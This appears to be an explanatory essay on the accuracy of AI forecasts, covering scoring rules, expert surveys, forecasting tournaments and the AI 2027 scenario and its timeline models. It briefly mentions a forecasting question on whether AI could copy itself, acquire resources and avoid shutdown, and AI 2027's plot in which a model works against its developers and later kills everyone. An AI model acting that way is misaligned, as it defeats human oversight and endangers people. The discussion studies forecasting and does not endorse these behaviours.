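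Thorstad's most useful objection for 2026 is his reply to the philosopher David Chalmers, who argued that a 10 percent gain in intelligence would bring at least a 10 percent gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers's evidence was that Alan Turing, only somewhat more capable than an average person, designed a computer, while the average person designed nothing of importance. Thorstad replied that this is one point on a curve, taken near the beginning, before the easy discoveries had run out. METR's finding that AI is speeding up research now is much better evidence than an anecdote about Turing, but it too covers only one stretch of the curve, so it can't show that the speed-up will continue through ten more doublings.

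### Asking opponents what would change their minds

In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies ways of making better predictions, ran an adversarial collaboration between 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The worried group, all experts in the field, gave a typical probability of 20 percent. The sceptics, mostly people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts, gave 0.12 percent. Together they looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would most change their probabilities.

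Such a question can change both sides' forecasts and still barely reduce their disagreement. Suppose a worried forecaster gives an event a 50 percent chance of happening by 2030, and would move their forecast to 24 percent if it happens and 16 percent if it doesn't. A sceptic gives the event a 10 percent chance, and would move to 1 percent if it happens and 0.02 percent if it doesn't. Their current gap of 20 points would widen to 23 if the event happened and narrow to 16 if it didn't. These numbers are invented, but the real ones offered little more hope of agreement.

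One of the best questions the participants found was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The institute expected the answer to one of the top questions to narrow the gap of roughly twenty percentage points between the sceptics and the worried group by about one point, or 5 percent. Neither group changed its forecasts much during the project. They disagreed far less about the long run. When the institute asked about a broader range of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a probability of 30 percent and the worried group 40. The participants could think of no event before 2030 that would resolve much of their disagreement about this century.

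In a second project, the institute built conditional trees. An interviewer asks an expert which near-term event would most change their estimate of a distant outcome, then asks what would matter next if that event happened. Interviews with 21 AI experts and three skilled generalist forecasters produced 75 questions. Eight forecasters then estimated how much each answer would shift their views on human extinction by 2100. By their estimates, the questions due by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting websites. But the forecasters were predicting how their own views would change, and nobody can check those predictions until the answers arrive.

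## How accurate have dated AI forecasts been?

Many dated AI forecasts have already come due and can be checked now. They range from 1950s predictions about machines that think as well as people to year-old predictions about a test score. Comparing forecasters requires a scoring rule that doesn't reward overconfidence.

### Scoring a probability

Forecasters are well calibrated if the events they call 80 percent likely happen about 80 percent of the time. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, measures how far each forecast was from the result. If p is the probability and o is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, the score is the average over all questions of

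(p − o)²

Zero is perfect and 1 is as bad as possible. Suppose that four out of five events happen:

| Forecasts | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 50% for every event | 0.25 |
| 100% for every event | 0.20 |
| 80% for every event | 0.16 |
| 95% for the four that happened, 20% for the one that didn't | 0.01 |

The third forecaster is perfectly calibrated but has no idea which event will fail to happen. The fourth does, and scores far better.

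Five questions are too few to expose overconfidence. If one person's 80 percent forecasts come true 80 percent of the time and another's come true only 60 percent of the time, a record of four out of five is only about 1.6 times as likely from the first person as from the second. A record of forty out of fifty is about 97 times as likely, provided the questions are independent. AI questions often aren't, because one strong model can settle a dozen of them at once.

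Even a long forecasting record is evidence only about the kind of question it covers. Someone who has predicted AI test scores well for two years may have no record of predicting the feedback loops, chip supplies and politics that a forecast of runaway change in the 2040s also depends on.

Many forecasters give no probabilities, which makes their records hard to interpret. The annual State of AI Report, which an investor publishes, ends with about ten predictions for the following year and grades the previous ones. Of 69 predictions since 2018, it counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, a success rate of 48 percent, or 57 percent with half credit for partial hits. Whether 48 percent is good depends on how bold the predictions were, which a list of hits and misses doesn't show.

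### Ninety-five predictions of human-level AI

The Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, built a database of 257 predictions about AI going back to the 1950s. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used the 95 that gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities. Stuart Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year. He took the midpoint of a range, the year by which a forecaster gave such AI even odds of arriving, or the median answer of a group. He had to guess what forecasters meant by phrases such as "within thirty years".

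The predicted dates varied widely, with some fifty years apart. If two experts' dates are fifty years apart, at least one is wrong by 25 years or more. The spread alone therefore shows that many predictions were inaccurate, even before anyone knows the right answer.

Armstrong and Sotala also tested two popular jokes about AI forecasts. The first, the Maes-Garreau law, is that experts predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. They rejected it because, of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate how long the forecaster would live, only 12 gave dates within five years of the expected death. They found some support for the second joke, that AI is always about twenty years away. Of the 62 predictions they classed as expert, 21 put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the other 33. Predicting AI in about twenty years makes the work seem important without exposing a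 mid-career forecaster to embarrassment if the prediction fails.

Fifteen of the predictions had already failed, and they had put AI about as many years away as the rest did. Armstrong and Sotala suspected that the newer predictions shared the errors of the old ones. The comparison is a little unfair, because a prediction made in 2000 for 2040 could not have failed by 2012. Any set of failures from that time would therefore lean towards short-range predictions. Some of the clustered predictions are only now reaching their dates. Someone who said in 2006 that AI was twenty years away meant 2026, and might be judged roughly right under a loose definition of human-level AI. But if people say "twenty years" in every decade, some of them will eventually look prescient.

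Armstrong and Sotala also had theoretical reasons to expect poor predictions. Psychologists have found that experts judge well when they face similar problems repeatedly, can break them into parts and quickly learn whether they were right. People who predict human-level AI face a unique event, may wait decades for feedback and can't agree on what the machine would be like. The only clear point in their favour is that people expect such predictions to contain errors.

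Armstrong and Sotala also distinguished between grind and insight. People are fairly good at predicting grind, which is progress that takes only money and hard work. Video game release dates, for instance, are often optimistic but seldom absurd. Insight is much harder to predict. Their example was the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture from 1859 that nobody had proved when they wrote, although mathematicians at least knew exactly what they were trying to prove. They complained that forecasters who reasoned from Moore's law to AI treated AI as pure grind, usually without showing that no insight was missing. Vinge's hardware argument has the same gap at its third step, where programmers have to find the software.

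### The spreadsheet error

Katja Grace, who studies AI forecasts at the research project AI Impacts, found that a misread spreadsheet produced the study's most quotable result, that experts and non-experts made indistinguishable predictions. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (2016), she pointed out that the public data did not record who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala seem to have used a column that recorded how each person had arrived at the prediction. One of its eight options, "expert authority", covered both experts who gave only their intuition and non-experts who relied on what experts had told them. It applied to 62 predictions, exactly the number of supposed experts, and Sotala agreed that this must have been the mistake. Kurzweil, I. J. Good and Hans Moravec were each counted as both experts and non-experts.

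Armstrong then sorted the predictions again by who had made them.

| Group | AI in 10–25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers trying to build human-level AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

Armstrong warned that the data were extremely sparse. Still, ordinary AI researchers' predictions clustered much less than the futurists' did, and people trying to build human-level AI were the most optimistic. That could be because they know more, or because people who expect quick success choose that work. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) guessed that such self-selection made the typical prediction about two decades too early.

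Grace's correction does not affect the wide disagreement among forecasts or the argument about missing feedback, because neither relied on the faulty column. The cluster around twenty years remains but is weaker. The claim that experts know no more than laypeople is no longer supported. It would have been doubtful even if the spreadsheet had been correct, because two groups can make similar predictions without being equally accurate.

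### Who should grade Kurzweil?

Ray Kurzweil has made far more checkable forecasts than most futurists. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he described life in 2009 and 2019 in detail. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) used the book as one of five case studies to test its methods. In 2010, Kurzweil graded his own 147 predictions for 2009 and counted 127 of them, or 86 percent, as correct or essentially correct. Armstrong recruited volunteers to grade the 2009 predictions, and their verdicts split roughly evenly between right and wrong, which he thought was pretty good for a ten-year forecast.

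The 2019 predictions did much worse. Armstrong divided them into 105 statements, which 34 volunteers graded. About half of the verdicts were "false" and 15 percent were "weakly false", while 24 percent were "true" or "weakly true". The volunteers unanimously rejected a prediction that phone calls would routinely include three-dimensional images projected through displays worn on the eyes. The best-scoring statement was that the human underclass would still be an issue. Kurzweil's predictions that most teaching and most meetings would happen remotely failed in 2019 but came true a year later. He was right about the technology but did not foresee that a pandemic would lead people to use it.

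The gap between 86 percent and about half has several causes besides vanity. A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong's post about the 2009 results, observed that the two men divided the book into predictions at different points. They may also have interpreted the wording differently, since "X is Y" can mean that X is always Y, usually Y, or Y at least once. If a forecaster gets 80 percent of individual claims right, the expected score on passages of three independent claims is 80 percent when each claim is graded separately, but 51 percent when the whole passage must be right. One reader who gave credit only when every part was basically right put Kurzweil at 10 to 20 percent, while Armstrong's more generous rule gave him over 50 percent.

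Misreading a prediction also tends to lower Kurzweil's score, because most random statements about the future are false. Vague wording raises his score when the grader is charitable, and IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* criticized his predictions for being hard to score.

The same problem affects a broader argument about futurists. In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, who cofounded Open Philanthropy, reported on a project he had commissioned to grade old predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because they were the "big three" of science fiction, not because their predictions had come true. Asimov and Clarke were right a little under half the time, and Heinlein did worse. Karnofsky concluded that futurists' records are not bad enough to justify ignoring long-range forecasts. The software engineer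 Dan Luu reached nearly the opposite view in *Futurist prediction methods and accuracy* (2022). He graded a different set of people, most of them professional futurists, and found the famous ones wrong far more often than right. He rated Kurzweil about 7 percent accurate. He also thought the novelists' graders had been too generous.

Karnofsky and Luu can both be right about their own samples. Karnofsky only needed a few bold successes to show that long-range prediction isn't hopeless. Luu wanted to know whose methods to copy, and found that people with deep knowledge of a field did better than those who applied one big idea to everything. Neither percentage accounts for how hard the predictions were. Being right 45 percent of the time would be excellent if an informed person in 1964 would have given each prediction a 5 percent chance, but poor if the chance had been 90 percent. It is hard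 for readers who already know what happened to judge how likely each prediction seemed at the time.

### The tournament of 2022

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, participants gave probabilities on questions with fixed rules, which removes much of that trouble. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Some were superforecasters, who had unusually accurate records on short-term questions, and the rest were experts on dangers such as AI, pandemics and nuclear war. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. Each group of superforecasters then merged with a group of experts for further debate before participants gave their revised forecasts.

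For questions about 2050 or 2100, the organisers couldn't wait for the answers before handing out rewards, so they used reciprocal scoring. Participants also predicted what other participants would say, and earned rewards for coming close. If you believe the others are trying hard to be accurate, your best guess at their answer should be near your best guess at the truth. But this method rewards a shared mistake as much as a shared insight. If everyone expects the others to say 1 percent, predicting 1 percent earns the reward whatever the real danger is.

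By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The table, based on the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, shows the probability each group had given to the actual outcome of each of four AI questions.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
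| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If we treat these as four yes-or-no questions, the superforecasters' Brier score is 0.82 and the experts' is 0.58. Answering 50 percent to every question would have scored 0.25. The results would favour the experts over the superforecasters by about 65 to 1 if the questions were independent, but they are not, because the same rapid improvement in language models produced all four outcomes.

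The experts' lead also shrinks when the climate questions are included, and the two groups were almost equally accurate across all 38 questions. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts' forecast for how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air was 60 times the actual amount, and superforecasters' was 32 times. Experts expected more from the technology than superforecasters did in both fields, which made them less wrong about AI but more wrong about climate. This is what we would expect to see if experts tended to be optimistic about their own subjects.

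Individuals in both groups failed to beat a simple program that extended the current trend, or even one that assumed nothing would change. The median of everyone's forecasts did much better than a typical individual, but still didn't beat the program that extended the trend. The forecasters might reply that many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events, which suit such programs.

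The organisers had hoped that short-term accuracy would show whose long-term forecasts deserved trust, but the correlations between accuracy on the 38 questions and beliefs about risks to humanity's survival were all close to zero. A few more questions will have answers in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then affirm that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human breadth, exists. Superforecasters gave this 1 percent and experts 9 percent. If he does, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 1.09 to 1, which is very weak evidence.

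### What thousands of researchers expected

Surveys reach more people than tournaments but usually give them less reason to think hard. Experts surveyed for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) typically gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence by a date between 2040 and 2050. AI Impacts then began a series of surveys of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. These surveys defined high-level machine intelligence as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave even odds of it by 2061 in the 2016 survey and by 2060 in the 2022 survey.

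Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The forecast date moved to 2047, 13 years earlier than the forecast made just over a year before. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in the meantime. Forecasters should respond to news, but the size of the change suggests that the earlier date rested on very little evidence.

Wording also affects the forecasts. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people, instead of every task. Their combined forecast was 2116, down from 2164 a year before. A machine that can do every task can presumably do every job, yet the forecast for tasks was 2047, 69 years earlier. The method of combining answers matters too. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*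 that each person gives only three points on a curve, so the analyst has to choose a curve for each person and then a way to merge them. If three researchers gave dates of 2035, 2050 and 2150, for example, the median would be 2050 but the mean would be 2078.

Critics have suspected that researchers worried about AI were more likely to reply to AI Impacts' survey. AI Impacts' *FAQ* says that the invitation didn't mention risk and that about 15 percent of those invited took part, a normal rate for such a large survey. That addresses one kind of bias, but even a representative sample of researchers could be wrong. AI Impacts itself sees little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable.

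Some of the surveys' forecasts can already be checked. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the report on the 2016 survey, noted that many milestones should arrive within ten years, which would show how accurate the experts were. The respondents expected AI to write a high-school essay by 2026, and language models were doing that by 2023. A forecast about mathematics was much further off. In December 2024, more than a thousand researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI's solution to one of them, which concerns the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow.

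The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a smaller panel of experts every month. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, reports a 2025 result on which the panel disagreed widely. A quarter of the experts gave AI at least an 81 percent chance of solving a Millennium problem by 2040, and another quarter gave it 30 percent or less. If AI does so, a forecast of 81 percent earns a Brier score of 0.04 and a forecast of 30 percent earns 0.49.

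The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in spring 2026 the experts on its panel gave a median date of 2050 for AGI. The question was when most of the panel would agree that a system exists that can outperform a strong professional on at least 90 percent of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The 2050 date assumes that this happens before 2100, which the experts gave an 80 percent chance. Combining the two answers gives a 50 percent chance of AGI by roughly 2057.

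The Forecasting Research Institute once reported a 23 percent chance of a "rapid" AI scenario by 2030, but the experts had predicted that 23 percent of the panel would choose that scenario as the closest match. These are different predictions, because someone could be certain that 23 percent of the panel would choose the scenario and also certain that those people would be wrong. The institute corrected the wording after a critic objected, according to the discussion of its *Introducing LEAP*.

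### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Short-term forecasts can be checked soon enough to learn from. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, graded 18 months of them, including his own. He joined the institute's panel in August 2025 and was more optimistic than most of its members. He forecast that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97 percent in 2030. Models reached 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, he forecast 23 percent by the end of 2026, but models reached 53 percent by the end of 2025. He also gave AI only a 7 percent chance of solving a Millennium-type problem by the end of 2027, a forecast with a Brier score of 0.86.

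Todd judges that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, and that AI experts underestimated it somewhat less. He thinks the heads of AI companies were a little too optimistic, since what they promised within six months tended to take six to 18 months. He also rates the scenario AI 2027 among the most accurate forecasts, although events have moved at 70 to 90 percent of the pace it predicted.

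Todd gives two reasons for his own errors. He had guessed that progress, which sped up in 2024, would slow about halfway back to its old rate, but it did not. He had also treated a rise from 10 to 12 percent on a benchmark as equal to a rise from 2 to 4, although steady progress would multiply the score, so the equivalent rise would be from 10 to 20. In March 2025 he had also made a broader claim, that the four main ways of improving AI, such as training larger models and giving them longer to think, would all keep working until 2028, and so far they have. He was forecasting progress through sustained work, which, as Armstrong and Sotala would have expected, was easier to predict than when a machine would solve a famous problem.

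However, "almost everyone" in Todd's title is too strong. Around the start of 2025, 421 people forecast how far AI would advance by the end of that year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts with the results.

| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems; skilled humans score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
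| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

A year ahead, these forecasters predicted the FrontierMath result almost exactly. They were not a typical group, since half of them expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. Even so, they forecast only about half of the AI companies' actual revenue, and they expected the public to be more worried than it was. They had good benchmark data to extrapolate from, but much less data on how people would react to AI.

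More recent forecasts have still underestimated the pace of progress. In spring 2026 the institute's experts and superforecasters expected that the best AI model at the end of the year would complete software tasks of about three and a half hours with 80 percent success, by METR's measure. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported a figure of three hours and six minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model.

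### Too early then, too late now

Older forecasts of AI mostly expected progress too early. Alan Turing estimated in 1950 that by 2000 machines would fool people 30 percent of the time in his imitation game, but they did not. The ultraintelligent machine that Good expected in the twentieth century did not appear either. Armstrong and Sotala mention a 2011 prediction that AI would be replacing scientists within a decade, which had not happened by 2021. In the 2022 tournament, by contrast, forecasters underestimated progress on AI benchmarks.

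The older forecasts and the recent ones were wrong about different things, so the recent underestimates don't mean that forecasters should move all their dates closer. Most of the old forecasts were about a complete machine with human abilities, while the new ones are mainly about scores on named tests a year or two ahead. The same person could underestimate next year's mathematics score and still expect human-level AI far too soon. In Epoch AI's survey, people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 did no better on the 2025 questions than people who expected it later. Some forecasters, such as Ege Erdil of Mechanize, give late dates because they doubt that benchmarks are much of a guide to replacing human workers, not because they expect slow progress on benchmarks.

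Todd and most other forecasters also correctly expected AI to have no large effect on economic growth or employment by now. This was the most relevant of the forecasts for anyone who, like Nordhaus, defines the singularity as explosive economic growth.

Underestimated benchmark scores don't show that a runaway has begun either. Someone who had extended the faster trend of 2024 at a constant rate would have beaten most of the experts without assuming that AI speeds up its own development. In a runaway, even forecasters who had already adopted the faster trend would keep underestimating scores, by a larger margin each time. Todd says his forecasts became more accurate after he switched to the faster trend at the end of 2025, although he also thinks he gave too little weight to further acceleration.

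## Is a detailed scenario such as AI 2027 a forecast or a story?

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the singularity forecast that drew the most attention in 2025, is written as a story about an invented company, told month by month until the company's machines far surpass people. It has a plot with two endings, but its supplements are full of the simulations and confidence intervals expected of a forecast. Scenario writers and forecasters have different aims, so readers need to know whether to judge it as a story or a forecast.

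### Preparing for several futures

Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, began writing scenarios in the 1950s to think through how a nuclear war might start and what could follow. He had no past nuclear wars to extrapolate from. In *The Year 2000* (1967), he and Anthony Wiener described a "surprise-free" future that continued existing trends, and then several variations on it.

Pierre Wack and his fellow planners at the oil company Shell made scenarios into a business tool. In the early 1970s they gave managers several accounts of the oil market, including one in which the producing countries restricted supply and prices jumped. When prices roughly quadrupled after the embargo of October 1973, Shell's managers had already thought about what they would do. The planners had also described calmer futures, so the episode doesn't show that they could forecast, though people often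 retell it as a successful prediction. Because anyone who writes enough different futures will probably describe something like the real one, scenarios should be judged by whether they help managers make better decisions.

Wack also warned planners not to offer high, middle and low versions of the same quantity, because managers would take the middle one as the forecast. The think tank CFG followed Shell's procedure for a set of AI scenarios it worked on from August 2024 to April 2025, and began by listing 25 factors that could shape the course of AI. Vinge's advice in 2005, to work out several credible scenarios and watch for the symptoms of each, belongs to the same tradition.

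### Why detail persuades

The details that make a scenario useful to a planner can mislead someone who reads it as a forecast. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated this in a 1983 paper on what they called the conjunction fallacy. In 1982 they had questioned 115 professional analysts at a forecasting conference. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely break off diplomatic relations in the following year, and the typical estimate was 0.14 percent. The other group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would break off relations, and the typical estimate was 0.47 percent.

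Those answers can't both be right, because every future that includes an invasion and a break also includes a break. The invasion gave the analysts a reason for the break, which made the whole sequence easier to imagine. But adding an event to a story can't make it more probable.

If a story has ten steps, each 80 percent likely, and the steps are independent, the chance that all of them happen is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent. The steps in stories about AI usually aren't independent. Suppose there is a 75 percent chance that AI research turns out to be easy, making each step 95 percent likely, and a 25 percent chance that it turns out to be hard, making each step 35 percent likely. Each step is still 80 percent likely overall, but the chance of all ten is now about 45 percent. In general, the chance of the whole story is the product of each step's chance given that the earlier steps have happened.

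The product of the steps' probabilities also covers only one exact sequence of events. Estimating the chance of superintelligence by 2030 requires adding up the probabilities of every route to it, including routes that no one has written a scenario about. A sceptic can make almost anything look unlikely by dividing it into enough steps. For example, most people get to work even though the trip involves dozens of steps that could go wrong.

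### What AI 2027 narrated

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, founded the AI Futures Project to write AI 2027. Scott Alexander, whose essay on the cancelled singularity of 1960 is discussed earlier, rewrote the team's draft to make it more engaging.

AI 2027 begins in mid-2025 with AI agents that can order a burrito but fail at many other tasks. A fictional company called OpenBrain then builds enormous data centres and trains a series of models, mainly to speed up its own research. China steals one of them. By March 2027 OpenBrain has automated its coding, and in the autumn its researchers find signs that the newest model is working against them. In the "race" ending, the company continues anyway, and AI eventually kills everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, it switches to models that people can monitor, and humanity survives.

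AI 2027 differs from Shell's method because its two endings share everything up to the autumn of 2027, so someone who prepared for both would still have no plan for slow progress. Kokotajlo and colleagues say their goal is "predictive accuracy", yet they also compare the project to the US military's war games about Taiwan, which are a form of preparation. They ran about 25 similar exercises and offered prizes for rival scenarios.

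They considered 2027 the single most likely year (the mode), but their medians were later, so they did not think the story's dates were more likely than not. Suppose a forecaster gives the event a 10 percent chance of happening in 2026, 20 percent in 2027, 15 percent in 2028, 10 percent in 2029 and 45 percent at some later date or never. The mode is 2027, but the median is 2029, and the chance of the event happening by the end of 2027 is 30 percent. *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander's announcement on Astral Codex Ten, suggested reading the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning there was roughly one chance in five that events would move at least that fast.

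AI 2027 differs from a novel because the AI Futures Project also published a model of when the decisive technology would arrive, and readers can check that model.

### How the timeline models worked

Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, tried to predict the first "superhuman coder". They defined this as an AI system that a company could run, on 5 percent of its computing power, as 30 times as many agents as it has research engineers, each finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as its best engineer. Their simpler model has six steps:

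1. Start from the best time horizon that METR had measured at 80 percent success, which was 15 minutes in March 2025.
2. Choose the horizon at which an AI would count as a superhuman coder. Eli Lifland chose ten years of work and Nikola Jurkovic a month and a half.
3. Assume that the horizon takes 4.5 months to double at first.
4. Choose how the doubling time changes. Lifland gave a 45 percent chance that it stays constant, 45 percent that each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the last, and 10 percent that each takes 10 percent more.
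5. Add about four months to make the system cheap and fast enough, and subtract about one because companies have better models than they release.
6. Shorten the total, because AI will increasingly help with the research.

Lifland and Jurkovic replaced most of these single numbers with ranges and ran the simulation many times. Both got a median date of 2027, with an 80 percent range of 2025 to 2039 for Lifland and 2025 to 2033 for Jurkovic.

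Their preferred model, "benchmarks and gaps", starts when AI matches the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research problems. It then adds time for each remaining difference between a benchmark and a real job. Lifland allowed three months for handling very large codebases, six for working without outside feedback and 5.5 for unforeseen problems. His median forecast with this model was 2028.

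Lifland and Jurkovic adjusted the models' dates to allow for politics, economics and the chance that the models were wrong. Lifland gave a median of 2030 and Jurkovic 2028. Three professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch gave 2033.

### A curve that ends on a fixed date

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. Its most important criticism was of the curve in which each doubling takes less time than the one before.

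If the first doubling takes T months, the next takes 0.9T, the one after that 0.81T, and so on. The first n doublings together take

T · (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1

As n grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero, so the total approaches 10T but never exceeds it. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into ten times the length of the first. With T at 4.5 months, the time horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, at the end of 2028. Written as a function of the months t since March 2025, the horizon in minutes is

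H(t) = 15 · (1 − t/45)^(−6.58)

At t = 45 the bracket is zero and the formula breaks down. When titotal used it to calculate the horizon in 2030, the result was a complex number, which can't be a length of time.

The table shows how much the choice of curve matters. Its figures use a working year of 2,000 hours and omit the last two steps of the model.

| Horizon required | Doublings needed | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
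|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | 10 | December 2028 | August 2027 |
| 10 years | 16.3 | April 2031 | April 2028 |
| Infinite | no limit | never | December 2028 |

The end date does not depend on how capable AI is at the start. A Reddit user reran the simulation with an initial horizon of 15 *nanoseconds* instead of 15 minutes, and the most likely date was still in 2026. An AI would then need about 46 doublings to reach a horizon of a month and a half. These would take 17 years at a constant 4.5 months each, but they take less than four because each doubling is faster than the last.

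The formula could still be a reasonable approximation over a short period, as titotal accepted, but there had to be a reason to prefer it to other accelerating curves. Its 10 percent also had no range of uncertainty. titotal fitted two curves to METR's data, each with three adjustable numbers, and they fitted about equally well. By 2030, one had reached infinity, while the other gave a horizon of a few months.

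titotal also ran the speed-up step backwards, which implied that AI research in 2025 was 66 percent faster than in 2022, although Jurkovic's own estimate of AI's help was 3 to 30 percent. The supplement showed a curve fitted to RE-Bench scores, but instead of that curve, the simulation used dates the forecasters had chosen. A graph the team had shared as AI 2027's prediction did not come from the model.

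To show how little the data could settle, titotal drew six curves that somebody could defend, without endorsing any of them.

| Curve | Horizon reaches 1.5 months | Horizon reaches 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling 20% shorter | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| AI 2027's accelerating curve, with Jurkovic's values | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
| Exponential at the pace of 2024–2025 | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
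| Gentle acceleration fitted to all the data | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| METR's exponential since 2019 | 2031 | 2035 |
| S-curve with a ceiling of 10 hours | never | never |

Later data allow a rough check. If the week-long horizon reported in November 2026 is for 50 percent success, the horizon at 80 percent was about ten hours, which rules out the two fastest curves, including the one that used AI 2027's central values. Going from 15 minutes to ten hours in 20 months means doubling every 3.8 months. At that pace the horizon would reach a month and a half in spring 2028, between the third and fourth curves. The S-curve still fits, but only because titotal happened to set its arbitrary ceiling at ten hours.

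### What the authors conceded

In its *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the AI Futures Project disputed most of the criticisms but admitted several errors, and it paid titotal $500. The largest error was a bug in the speed-up step. In an example Lifland and Jurkovic later gave, research goes 1.1 times as fast as normal today and will go 8.5 times as fast with a superhuman coder. They had meant it to go 1.87 times as fast at the halfway point, but the code used 3.06. Fixing this made the median nine months later. With all the other corrections, including some from a second critic, Lifland's median in the simpler model moved from August 2027 to November 2029, and the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 percent to 30 percent.

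That is a big change to a result only months old, but the team was right that 30 percent is still far too high to ignore.

The AI 2027 team defended the accelerating curve and said they should have given it more weight. One of their arguments is that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, which an exponential never reaches. Even if that is true, it shows only that growth must outpace an exponential at some point. It doesn't show that this has started, or that each doubling will take 10 percent less time than the one before.

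They also argued that long tasks have more skills in common than short ones do, so that going from 1,000 years to 2,000 takes less new ability than going from one minute to two. titotal thought the opposite was likely for current AI, because it learns from examples and there are far more tutorials for week-long jobs than for year-long ones. Nguyen and Fithian later found that equal steps in time horizon got harder on METR's longer tasks, which gives titotal some support, but nobody has comparable data on tasks that take years.

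The underlying disagreement is about how to use an uncertain model. titotal wanted strong theory or a good match with past data before anyone based life decisions on a model, and recommended plans that would work under extreme uncertainty. Lifland answered that people can't avoid betting on AI timelines. A student deciding whether to spend years at law school, for example, is betting on when AI will do legal work, even without writing down a probability. He thinks intuition plus a flawed model is better than intuition alone. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* also found titotal's demand for a close fit to past data excessive in places.

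Lifland's argument justifies building the model, but not letting readers think that the data produced the dates. In December 2025, he and Jurkovic added a disclaimer that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment". The disclaimer would have been more useful in April, before about a million people visited the site.

### How 2025 and 2026 compared with the story

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own scenario in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*. They compared how fast each measured quantity was moving with the pace the scenario predicted, and estimated that overall progress was at about 65 percent of that pace.

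Some of the misses were large. AI 2027 predicted that the best score on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, would rise from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October instead of June, but its annualized revenue was about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. Lifland and Kokotajlo judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on pace, including that AI agents would be unreliable, although the race between the leading companies was closer than they had imagined.

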